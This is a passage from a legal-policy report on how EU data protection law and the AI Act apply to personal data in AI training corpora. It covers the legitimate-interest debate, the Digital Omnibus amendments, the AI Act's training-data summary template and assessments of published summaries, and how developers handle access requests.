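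The developer must take measures at every stage. Before collection, it must filter and exclude sources. Afterwards, it must delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, including when someone makes a plausible request. During development, it must test the model against extraction attacks and install output filters. Once the model is in use, the developer must constantly monitor the answers and react when sensitive data appear. A company that collects everything without filters and calls the health data incidental cannot use this route.

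The comparison with a search engine has weak points. A search engine operator links to pages hosted elsewhere and can remove a link quickly, whereas a developer keeps its own copy of the data and produces a model from which it cannot easily remove anything. The EDPB asks for relevant similarities but does not say what they are in the case of model training. Protection on request also works only if people know what to ask for. Anyone can look up her own name in a search engine, but Ms K. cannot search a closed corpus. And although the EDPB warns against treating the judgment as a general exemption, almost every developer of a large language model would need to rely on it. Developers object that guidelines cannot guarantee how the Court will rule. The Court has not extended *GC and Others* to AI training, and a company that relies on the analogy bears the risk that it never will.

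### The Cologne decision on Meta's AI training

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had to apply many of these tests more than a year before the draft guidelines appeared. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on what adult users in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25).

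The court accepted training AI as a legitimate purpose. It also found the processing necessary, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody could anonymise reliably and completely. In the balancing test, it followed the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 and gave weight to Meta's measures to reduce the impact. Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, and would leave out direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. It had announced its plans in 2024 and told users about them in its apps. Users could object or make their posts non-public. The court acknowledged that the posts might contain sensitive data and data about children and other third parties, but did not consider this decisive.

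The court treated special categories of data differently for users and for the people they write about. Users who publish their own sensitive data on an open profile have themselves made that data public. For third parties, the court drew on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition takes effect once the person asks for removal. This is more favourable to the company than the EDPB's later draft, which also requires filtering before anyone complains.

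The ruling is final, but it came in urgent proceedings and rests on a summary assessment, and other courts are free to disagree with it. It was consistent with the position of the Irish authority, which supervises Meta and had decided not to intervene.

Scrapers should be careful about relying on the Meta ruling. Meta was using posts from its own platforms, a situation the draft guidelines expressly exclude, and could reach most of the people concerned through its apps. The court counted notice and the chance to object in Meta's favour. A developer that scraped Ms K.'s forum can't notify people or let them object in the same way.

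### How Article 88c disappeared and came back

The Commission wants to settle the question through the Digital Omnibus, which would add Article 88c to the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes the article as recognising developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, still subject to necessity and a balancing test. Developers would have to minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. Today, people who object have to give reasons relating to their own situation. The Commission also proposed an exception for special categories of data, which Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes as covering sensitive data that are present in the training data or remain in the model even though the developer does not need them.

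The proposal drew criticism of both its policy and its drafting. In their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest but saw no need to write this into the law, as Roccia reports. If the legislators kept the clause, they wanted more transparency and clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, lists drafting problems such as the vague phrase "where appropriate" and the lack of a definition for the "operation" of AI.

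The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the clause. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on their draft of 15 April, and the rejection held for about five months. Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, explained the rejection in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It argued that the clause added nothing, because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, and that a clause about one technology did not fit a law that applies to all of them. Singling out one lawful ground could also suggest that it ranks above the others, when each controller has to choose and justify its own. Cyprus added that developers might find an unconditional right to object hard to put into practice.

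In May the Presidency offered a compromise. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that a new draft contained a recital to this effect. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no rule of its own. The GDPR's recitals already mention direct marketing and network security as examples of legitimate interests. The Presidency still refused to add an article, and a June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), gives the further reason that AI-specific wording might prejudge the balancing test in individual cases.

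Supporters of reform thought this was far too little. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the statute, lengthening the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. A Council vote planned for 29 June did not take place after Germany gathered enough opposition, according to iubenda's *AI Omnibus adopted*, and Ireland took over the presidency two days later.

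By September the article had returned, renumbered 88bis, in a leaked Irish draft that the privacy organisation noyb made public in *KI* (2026). noyb also published drafting proposals in which Germany asked for more, including limits on people's rights to information and correction from AI companies.

### What the Council agreed on 21 October 2026

Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test still applies, because it is part of the legitimate interest ground the article refers to. The Council also specified that safeguards and the ordinary right to object apply to all such processing, whichever ground the company chooses.

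The exception for special categories is narrower. It covers sensitive data that are in the training data incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data has to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. For Ms K.'s health remark, this would put much of what the EDPB derives from *GC and Others* into the statute, and developers would no longer have to argue that they resemble a search engine.

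The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged but added an article on pseudonymisation that would write the relative approach of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. The article's limits for contractors and onward transfers are much like those the EDPB already sets. A developer that buys pseudonymised training data could benefit, but one that trains on ordinary web pages containing names would not.

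The Council of the EU presented the whole package as simplification in its press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes its aim of clarifying the lawful ground while maintaining appropriate safeguards. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister of state for European affairs, expected lower compliance costs and more competitiveness and innovation. These reasons for wanting certainty do not address the Cypriot Presidency's point that the authorities already accept legitimate interest, so the article must either change little or change the outcome of the balancing test.

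Schrems expects it to change the outcome. In September, he warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI corporations. After the October vote, noyb wrote in *AI* (2026) that the article was a "digital expropriation" that would automatically make AI-related processing lawful, even for people who were never customers of an AI company and for data from decades ago. noyb dismissed the added safeguards because they repeat Articles 21 and 24 GDPR, which apply anyway.

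noyb is right about the safeguards, but "automatically" goes too far if the balancing test remains. Its more modest claim, that companies would win that test in almost every case, is harder to dismiss. The Presidency had itself warned in June that such wording could prejudge the test. A court that reads in the GDPR that AI training may rest on legitimate interest will probably hesitate to find that it usually does not.

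Several governments opposed the article itself. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the article would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Of these four, only Estonia then voted against the Council's position, together with Germany and Austria, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany had wanted an impact assessment beforehand and, as Cornelißen reports, considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. It was not voting against AI training, which explains why noyb could describe the article as having Germany's support.

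Parliament is divided as well. Its two lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in the autumn. Kaljurand said at an event in Brussels that she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Ströbele Romero quotes Salla as calling for a "real deregulation agenda". Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and netzpolitik.org's running coverage, *Digitaler Omnibus*, had reported no earlier decision by the second half of November. Negotiations with the Council and Commission can start only once Parliament has its position, and they may still change any line of Article 88bis.

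## Writing the public summary that the AI Act requires

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, a developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if it has a lawful ground for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107, it should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and take account of trade secrets.

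The practical effect of this compromise depends on the template, which appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasons for it. Providers must use the template, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The notice mentions data protection among the interests the summary serves, because people can find information about scraped data and user data in one place. However, the summary does not replace the information that a developer owes individuals under the GDPR.

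The form covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not cover documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

### The model and the size of its corpus

In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the date the model entered the EU market and the latest date of data collection. It also describes the languages in the corpus. For each type of data, it describes the content in general terms and ticks one of three size bands.

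| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

These bands are so wide that two text corpora in the middle one can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. The figures also cover all sources together, so a reader cannot tell whether forum posts make up one per cent or thirty per cent of the text.

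### Datasets, scraped websites and user data

In the second part, the provider states where the data came from, and the detail required depends on the type of source. The most detail is required for publicly available datasets, which anyone can download free of charge. The provider must name and link to each large one, defined as more than 3 per cent of all the publicly available data of the same type used for training. A general description is enough for the rest. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that threshold, and a provider that combines many small ones may have none to name.

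For data licensed from rights holders, the provider only has to state that it has licensing agreements and which types of data they cover. It has to name private datasets from other sources, such as data brokers, only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise it describes them in general terms, including whether they contain personal data.

A provider that scraped websites, or hired someone to do so, must name the crawlers used and explain how they treat robots.txt files, paywalls and CAPTCHA tests. It must also state when the data was collected, describe the kinds of website scraped, and list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. After a crawl of two million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 and a smaller firm only 1,000.

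Soon after the template's publication, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether the 10 per cent applied to each type of data or to all of them together, or how to measure the size of the content. The answer affects which sites appear, because a video takes up far more storage than a discussion thread, so a single ranking by file size would favour video sites over forums. The template calls for a "representative" list across types of data but does not explain how to produce one. In an earlier draft, the AI Office (2025) had asked large providers for a separate list for each type.

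The domain list also omits any website whose pages the developer obtained through someone else's dataset. The template treats Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, as a publicly available dataset. A developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl therefore has to name the archive but not the websites in it.

The provider answers two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on people's prompts and other interactions with the model and one on data from the provider's other services, such as email or social media. If either answer is yes, the provider describes the services and types of data involved. It does not have to disclose personal information, and the European Commission refers people who want to know more to the providers' privacy statements.

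The summary needs an entry for synthetic data if the provider trained its model on the output of another AI model. The provider names any general-purpose models on the market whose output it used. It describes other models, including its own unreleased ones, in general terms, and may have to include their training data in the description. Without this rule, a company could train an internal model on undisclosed sources, use that model's output to train the public one, and report only synthetic data. A final field covers everything else, such as scanned books and examples written by paid workers.

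### Opt-outs and illegal content

The last part of the form covers how the provider processed the data. The provider must explain how it identified and respected the opt-outs from text and data mining that EU copyright law allows rights holders to declare. It also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the corpus, for instance with keyword lists or software that recognises child sexual abuse material.

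The summary has no equivalent field for people who object to the use of their personal data. A provider that keeps a list of such people, or removes names and telephone numbers before training, can mention this in an optional field for other information. These measures matter more to Ms K. than the copyright opt-outs, which depend on the forum's operator or whoever wrote the post.

### What the template leaves out, and why

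The provider does not have to disclose individual works, page addresses, the names of licensing partners or the exact mix of sources. The European Commission's reasons are that the Act requires only a summary and that how a provider chooses and curates its sources can be a trade secret. The Commission considers little detail necessary for licensed data because the rights holders already know about the agreements they signed. This makes sense for copyright, but the people mentioned in licensed material did not sign anything. For example, a newspaper can license an archive that contains an article about Ms K. without her knowing.

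The January 2025 draft of the template would have required providers to disclose more than the final version does, including separate overall sizes for their licensed, acquired and scraped data and the number of datasets they had acquired. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future recognised categories of data sources from its own blueprint for the template in the final version. But it complained that the Commission had reduced the detail and replaced precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges.

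More figures would still not show how the developer chose and filtered its data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that mandates of this kind in the EU and California will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind the datasets stay hidden. The template expressly excludes one such practice, the selection of data to make a model more capable. For personal data, filtering can matter as much as the source, since two developers may collect the same posts but only one may delete those that contain a telephone number.

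As a partial remedy, the Commission recommends that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list and used its content. This is voluntary, and the wording concerns copyrighted works and other protected material that rights holders have put online, so someone probably could not use it to ask about a post that another person wrote about her.

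### Deadlines and open-source models

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must publish the summary no later than the day it places a new model on the EU market, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. If they can no longer obtain some of the information, or can do so only with disproportionate effort, they may leave it out but must state and justify the omission.

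When a provider trains a model further on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

The AI Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, but they must still publish the summary required by Article 53(1)(d). Publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data, so an exemption from the summary would have left a large gap in transparency.

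### A slow start

In the first months, hardly any large company complied. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published alongside new models in the second half of 2025, and found only short passages that fell far short of the template. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules, and in March 2026 the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began, which fits that suspicion.

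The AI Office soon sent model providers its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU's AI supervisors had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form.

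### How researchers graded the first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for assessing the quality of a summary. It uses six criteria: clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. Assessors check 242 items, such as whether the provider has given a contact address. They score each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiply the score by a weight for the item's importance. They then average the results by section and convert the totals into grades from A to F.

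A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't have its title.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
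| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four proper summaries show that a small organisation can complete the form well, but a high grade does not necessarily mean that outsiders learn much about the corpus. Bria AI says it trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, so it could score well with a short document. The assessors also had only the published documents, so they could mark an answer as inconsistent or irrelevant but could not check it against the corpus.

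The section on scraping is the most relevant to people whose data a crawler collected, but the overall grades do not show how weak it can be. In Bielik's summary, this section scored 51 per cent for usefulness, the lowest of any section. SmolLM3 and Apertus have no usefulness score for scraping because the method leaves out criteria that do not apply to a model.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the same team had found 39 summaries by 7 August, including many from large companies. The average grade had fallen to about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The most serious gap was that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, which is released in dated versions, but did not state which version they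 used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website operators could not tell which ones to block.

Vague wording was common too. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google covered whole families of models with one document, despite significant differences in their training.

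By the start of December 2026, the team's running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The team could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thought needed one. Small European developers such as Pleias still had the best grades. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+.

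### Three published summaries compared

Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 is strongest on public datasets, where Blankvoort and colleagues gave it almost full marks. However, SmolLM3 is a modified version of an earlier model, and the summary gives no details of that model's data. SpeakLeash's summary for Bielik has the same limitation, because Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. The summary includes helpful details about the added data, such as the use of Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, but refers readers to separate papers for parts of its dataset list. Anyone who wants to know what such a model was trained on also has to find the original model's summary, which may not exist until 2027 if the original is from before August 2025.

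OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model that is not based on an earlier one. It is dated 2 September, the day before the model entered the EU market, so it was on time. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. The only large public dataset it listed was text from Common Crawl, and it did not give the version. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and gave a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026.

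In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of websites, including technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", but no domain names. The form's instructions call for names such as example.com and suggest supplying them as a downloadable file, which makes little sense if categories are enough. This weakens the defence a company could try to base on the Commission's notice, which refers to a list "in a summarised narrative form".

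OpenAI's entries on user data are confusing. It answered no to the question about interactions with the model and yes to the one about its other products, then explained that it may train on ChatGPT conversations if users' settings allow it. A reader who stopped at the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI does not train on people's prompts.

In July, Maynard (2026) gave a mixed assessment of xAI's summary for Grok 4.5. The summary added to a new, comparable record of source categories, but its size bands did not show how much data xAI had used compared with other companies. He also cautioned that all such figures are self-reported and unaudited. The GPT-6 Astra summary is similarly mixed. It is more informative than the short passages of 2025, especially on crawlers and synthetic data, but still too general for anyone who wants to know about a particular website.

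### What Ms K. could find out

Suppose Ms K. reads the GPT-6 Astra summary to find out whether the 2011 forum page was used to train the model. The page was still online after March 2013, so it falls within the collection period, and a forum could count as a community site. OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information but does not say which details it removes. She can conclude that her page may be in the corpus, which she could have guessed without the summary.

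A summary that followed the template exactly would help her only if the forum was large enough. If its domain was in the top 10 per cent, she would know that the developer had used content from the forum, though not whether this included her page. If the domain was missing, the developer might still have used her page, because the forum could be in the other 90 per cent or the page could have come from Common Crawl or a private dataset. The list also gives only the main part of each address. If the forum was one of thousands on a shared hosting service, she would find only the name of the service and could not tell whether the developer had used her forum.

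Even so, a named domain would be useful to her. As Dehshiri explains, people can use a summary to justify a request for access to their data, and consumer organisations can use one as evidence when they sue on behalf of many people. A developer would find it harder to dismiss a request from someone who can point to the forum on the developer's own list than one from someone with only a general suspicion.

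If an accurate list of all domains, including those in Common Crawl and the private datasets, did not include the forum, Ms K. would know that the developer had not taken the page from there. She would still have to consider copies on other sites. A full list of page addresses with dates would show whether the crawler had copied her thread, and when. With either list, she would still need to see the text used for training to find out whether a filter had later deleted her telephone number, and whether her name and the remark about her health were still there.

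## Informing people whose data were scraped

The AI Act's summary describes a corpus to the general public, while the GDPR requires a developer to tell individuals that it holds their data (Article 14) and give them access to it if they ask (Article 15). Both GDPR duties are hard to meet with a web corpus, because the developer holds data about millions of people and mostly does not know who they are.

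### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from anyone other than the person concerned. This covers both scraping and reusing a dataset that someone else scraped. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the developer must tell people its identity and contact details, its purpose and legal basis, the categories of data, the recipients and any transfer outside the EU. To ensure fair processing, it must also tell them how long it will keep the data, any legitimate interest it relies on, what rights they have and where the data came from.

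The developer has to inform people within a reasonable period, and at most one month after obtaining their data. If it contacts the person or passes the data on sooner, it must inform them by that point. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose must inform people before it starts. For example, a search engine operator must do so before training a model on pages it crawled for its index.

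For particularly sensitive data, the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) recommends that developers also wait a reasonable time between informing people and training the model. If Ms K. learns about the corpus only after training, she can no longer keep the remark about her health out of that model.

### When a public notice is enough

Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller does not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provision mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB warns that controllers with other purposes should not rely on the exception routinely. However, as Dehshiri notes, the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT had acknowledged that the exception could apply to data scraped from public sources.

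The developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against how not being told would affect them. It makes this assessment for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

In one example, a developer collects social media pages and forum posts going back 20 years. They may concern millions of people but contain no direct identifiers, and the developer has no way to contact their authors. Notifying each person would be disproportionate, so the developer publishes the information on its website. It also takes protective measures, such as excluding pages that directly identify people.

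In the second example, a provider fine-tunes a language model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people who share a specialist jargon. The provider has their full names, email addresses and participant numbers, so it has to inform each of them.

The examples differ in size, age, identifiability and means of contact all at once, so they offer little guidance on cases in between. Ms K.'s page is old and one of billions, as in the first example, but it gives her name and telephone number. A developer that followed the first example closely would have excluded the page. A developer that kept it can still argue that informing everyone would be disproportionate, but it cannot claim that its case is the one the EDPB described.

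When data directly identify people, the CNIL wants a case-by-case assessment, including whether the developer should look for a way to contact them. It treats contact details more than ten years old as unreliable. A telephone number from 2011, for example, may now belong to a stranger, who would receive a message about the previous owner. Searching for a person's current address would mean collecting more data about them, which is one reason the CNIL accepts a general notice for most scraping of indirectly identifying data. Because the developer assesses the dataset as a whole, the sensitivity of a single page will rarely change the result.

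### What the public notice must contain

A developer that relies on the exception must always publish the information it would otherwise have sent. The EDPB expects it to indicate its sources, say whether they are publicly accessible, and describe the crawler's characteristics. If the list of sources is incomplete, the developer should describe the types it left out and explain why. The EDPB also recommends, but does not require, a searchable list of page addresses. Developers that reuse a dataset should provide a way to contact whoever compiled it. Depending on the circumstances, they may also need to take further measures, such as carrying out and publishing a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to people.

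The CNIL asks for less detail than the EDPB's draft. A developer that used only a few sources should name them. If it used very many, the CNIL generally considers categories such as "specialised discussion forums" sufficient, perhaps with the names of a few main sites. The CNIL's guidance dates from January 2026, six months before the EDPB's draft. If the EDPB keeps its draft wording, a notice that satisfies the CNIL today could be too vague under the common European guidance.

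According to the CNIL, the training data summary required by the AI Act can supply some of this information, but the provider has to add the rest. If the developer cannot identify people in the corpus, even to answer their requests, it must also state this in the notice. The CNIL recommends explaining which details people can provide to help the developer identify them.

Even a good notice reaches only people who look for it. Ms K. has no account with the developer and no reason to read its privacy policy. The notice is more likely to help her indirectly, if a journalist or a consumer organisation finds the forum on the list and reports it.

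### The right of access and its limit

Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller whether it is processing their data. If it is, they are entitled to a copy of the data, to much of the information listed in Article 14, and to any available information about the source. The controller must respond free of charge within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests.

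Unlike Article 14, Article 15 has no exception for disproportionate effort. The controller can refuse a request or charge a fee if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove this. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would make refusal easier by limiting access to "data protection purposes", according to noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026). Ms K. would probably still qualify for access, but a novelist seeking evidence for a copyright claim might not.

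For training data, the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) explains that the copy can include extracts from the corpus if people need them to exercise their other rights effectively. It recommends adding any annotations and metadata. The developer must protect other people's rights and trade secrets, so it might have to black out the other users' posts in Ms K.'s thread. The CNIL also requires scrapers to keep the domain names and page addresses of what they collected, so that they can give them to people who ask. A French developer may therefore leave page addresses out of its public notice but must be able to produce them on request.

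The main obstacle is Article 11, under which a controller that does not need to identify people does not have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If the controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person making a request, it has to tell her so if possible. The right of access then does not apply unless she supplies additional information that lets the controller identify her. The CNIL expects this to be common with training datasets, and mentions a username or an image as details that people could supply.

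### What happens when Ms K. asks

Suppose Ms K. asks a developer for everything its corpus contains about her, and gives her name and current email address. The email address does not appear on the 2011 page, so a search for it finds nothing. Her name may appear on thousands of pages, most of them about other people. She can improve the search by giving more details, but each has drawbacks.

| Detail supplied | What it could find | Why it might fail |
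|---|---|---|
| Old telephone number | The forum page and any copies that include the number | A filter may have removed the number before training |
| Address of the forum page | The copy made by the crawler | The developer may not have kept page addresses, and copies on other sites have different ones |
| Username | Posts under that name | It does not find what others wrote about her |
| A sentence from the page | Exact copies on any site | She has to remember the wording, and may have to disclose her illness |

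The first row shows how a privacy safeguard can interfere with access. IAPP's *Why data subjects rights to LLM training data are not relevant* describes a conundrum in which authorities want developers both to honour individual rights over training data and to anonymise it. These demands conflict only when anonymisation is incomplete, because nobody would need access to data that no longer concerned them. For example, a filter that removes Ms K.'s telephone number but leaves her name and illness makes her harder to find without making her anonymous.

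The developer might reply that it cannot identify her because it has no index of people. This alone should not satisfy Article 11, since software can scan a corpus for a telephone number or a sentence without such an index, and full-text search tools already exist for some open corpora. The burden of the scan is not a clear excuse either. Linklaters' *EU EDPB guidelines on subject access requests intentionally disproportionate* criticised the EDPB's general guidance on access for recognising no proportionality limit on how far a controller must search, and argued that the freedom to run a business might also deserve some weight.

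Searching the corpus for Ms K. is itself processing of her personal data. The search gathers scattered pages into one file and links them to her current email address, and perhaps to an illness she had to mention so that the developer could find them. If the developer searches by name, the file may also include pages about other people with the same name. The CNIL warns that the exercise of rights cannot justify overly intrusive methods. A permanent index of everyone named in the corpus would help the developer answer requests quickly, but it would also let its staff look up anyone. A single scan for the details Ms K. supplied, with the results deleted once they are no longer needed, would be easier to defend.

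The developer must also check that the request comes from her. A passport would prove her name, but not that she is the woman on the forum page. A code sent to the old telephone number would be better evidence if she still uses it. According to the EDPB, as quoted in Timelex's *All you need to know about the right of access*, a controller may generally ask for no more data than it needs to identify the person, and may use it only to answer the request. If the check is too weak, a former partner could pose as Ms K. and receive the whole file. *GDPR* (2020), an investigation of 341 controllers, found that almost half of those that handled its access requests had flaws that could compromise people's privacy.

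### Asking what the model has retained

Ms K. may also want to know whether the model itself has retained anything about her. She is entitled to an answer only if the model contains personal data. The Hamburg authority holds that no language model does, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models are themselves personal data and that people therefore have a right of access to them.

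Where the GDPR applies to a generative model, the CNIL recommends that developers draw up a list of carefully chosen questions to check what the model has memorised about a person. They should give her the findings, including examples of outputs that contain her data. If they find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, they should tell her that too.

*The right of access to large language models* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, compares four ways a company can answer an access request. The company can ask the model standard questions, such as what it knows about the person. It can also search its logs for prompts and answers that mention her, let her write the prompts herself, or tell her what the training data contained. The firm thinks the logs come closest to the purpose of the right of access, because they show which data the company has actually obtained from the model. But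 they do not show what someone could obtain from it later, and the company would have to search other users' conversations for her name.

For someone as little known as Ms K., the standard questions are the least reliable method. The model may invent an illness or describe a namesake, and she could mistake the answer for information the developer holds about her. Information about the training data would be more useful to her, provided she understands that a page in the corpus may not have left a trace in the model.

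### How OpenAI has answered requests

The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes the most informative documented case. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland. In October 2024, sixteen months after the request, OpenAI gave a fuller answer and a copy of the personal data it held, but the complainant still found their data too hard to access.

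OpenAI then explained that its training data was unstructured and not linked to particular identities, and that it had no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about a person. It had searched for the complainant's verified address and found no match. It promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs.

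If Ms K. received the same answer, she would learn only that the search had not found her email address. The Data Protection Commission did not rule on whether such a search is enough. It closed the case as amicably resolved because the complainant did not reply when asked whether they were satisfied. The case therefore shows what OpenAI was able or willing to do in 2024, but does not set a standard for other developers.

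In March 2023, the privacy and security researcher Łukasz Olejnik wrote to OpenAI after ChatGPT had attributed papers to him that he had not written. He asked what data the company held about him and requested a correction. Gawronski, who filed a complaint for Olejnik with the Polish data protection authority, says in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023) that OpenAI first blocked ChatGPT from answering questions containing Olejnik's name and treated the request as fulfilled. It later sent a standard document and general information about its models and sources. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik writes that three months of correspondence never produced a comprehensible answer about what data OpenAI held and how it had obtained them. Blocking his name might have stopped some false statements, but it did not inform him about the training data.

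In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had got wrong. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that OpenAI replied to the access request in June, in a letter noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority referred the case to Ireland, where it was still pending about nineteen months after the complaint.

All three cases concern OpenAI and requests from the early years of ChatGPT, so they do not show how developers in general respond today. Figures for other kinds of company vary widely. Of 121 access requests connected with its cases since 2018, noyb judged that companies had answered only 16.5 per cent satisfactorily and had ignored almost 30 per cent. These requests came from disputes that noyb had chosen to pursue, so the results are probably worse than average. The investigation in *GDPR* could not obtain data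 from 36 per cent of the websites it targeted, but those that dealt with a request took 16.4 days on average. Most of these companies could look up a customer by account or email address, which a developer cannot do for someone like Ms K., who appears in its corpus only because a crawler found an old forum page.

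## Publishing a corpus that anyone can inspect

If a developer published its corpus, Ms K. could search it for the forum page without sending an access request, but so could anyone else. Whoever publishes a corpus therefore has to justify the release under the GDPR and choose a form that exposes people as little as possible.

### Why publication needs its own legal ground

Publishing a corpus that contains personal data is processing under the GDPR, whose definition includes dissemination and "otherwise making available" (Article 4(2)). A company that may lawfully train on a page therefore also needs a legal basis under Article 6 to publish its copy. The basis for training may not cover publication, which has a different purpose and different effects.

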